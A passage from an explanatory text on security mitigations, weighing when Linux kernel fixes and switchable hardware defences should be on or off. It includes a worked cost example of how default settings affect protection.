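A laboratory that runs only its own simulations could turn off the first two groups and recover most of the speed it lost. A cloud company that rents virtual machines to strangers should keep the fixes for virtual machines. When researchers find another flaw, Linux's developers add its fix to the relevant groups, so administrators usually don't have to decide again.

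Turning off the defences that protect the kernel also weakens those that protect programs from each other. The kernel's memory map includes all of the computer's memory, so a program that can read the kernel can read other programs. Administrators also have to remember that a machine with one user may still run malicious software, and that a private server may later have outside customers.

### Defences with a switch

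Designers can also build in a defence that customers can turn on or off. Suppose the circuit adds $2 million to a company's costs, and using it would add $10 million a year. If an attack appears after four years, the company has saved $40 million by leaving the defence off until then, and it avoids a $50 million retrofit because the circuit is already there. If no attack ever appears, the company has wasted $2 million on the circuit.

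The circuit still takes up space on every chip, and engineers have to test the product with the defence on and off. They also have to protect the switch, since an attacker who controls the machine's software could turn the defence off. Above all, the circuit has to work against the attack that eventually appears. ECC was already available when GPUHammer appeared, but it was not strong enough to stop GPUThor.

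Software switches are cheaper and easier to change than hardware ones. Red Hat's *Controlling the Performance Impact of Microcode and Security Patches* explained how customers could turn off the company's Meltdown and Spectre fixes individually. Nordeus shows that turning off each fix took one command, which also made the fixes' overhead easy to measure.

A defence that is disabled by default tends to stay disabled. To turn it on, customers have to hear about the attack, find the setting and accept a measurable slowdown in return for protection they can't measure. Even experts may leave the default alone, as Firefox's developers did after Linux 5.16. Linux still lets programs share a core on processors where this exposes them to Microarchitectural Data Sampling, because its developers considered the risk acceptable given how much the alternative would reduce performance.

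Turning the defence on by default has the opposite problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 customers are at risk. The defence costs each customer $1,000 a year, and going without it costs each at-risk customer $30,000 on average. Only one in ten customers changes a setting that is wrong for them.

- If the defence starts on, 905 customers keep it, at a total cost of $905,000.
- If it starts off, 45 of the customers at risk stay unprotected. Their losses and the cost of protecting the other five come to about $1.36 million.
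- If every customer had the right setting, the total would be $50,000.

Starting with the defence on is better here, but starting with it off would be better if the average loss were below $20,000. The total is far above $50,000 either way, so it is worth finding a default that suits each customer. Linux partly does this by using page-table isolation only on processors that need it, and by turning on the fixes for virtual machines only if the kernel can host them. It can't detect whether the owner trusts the people using those virtual machines, so an administrator still has to decide that.
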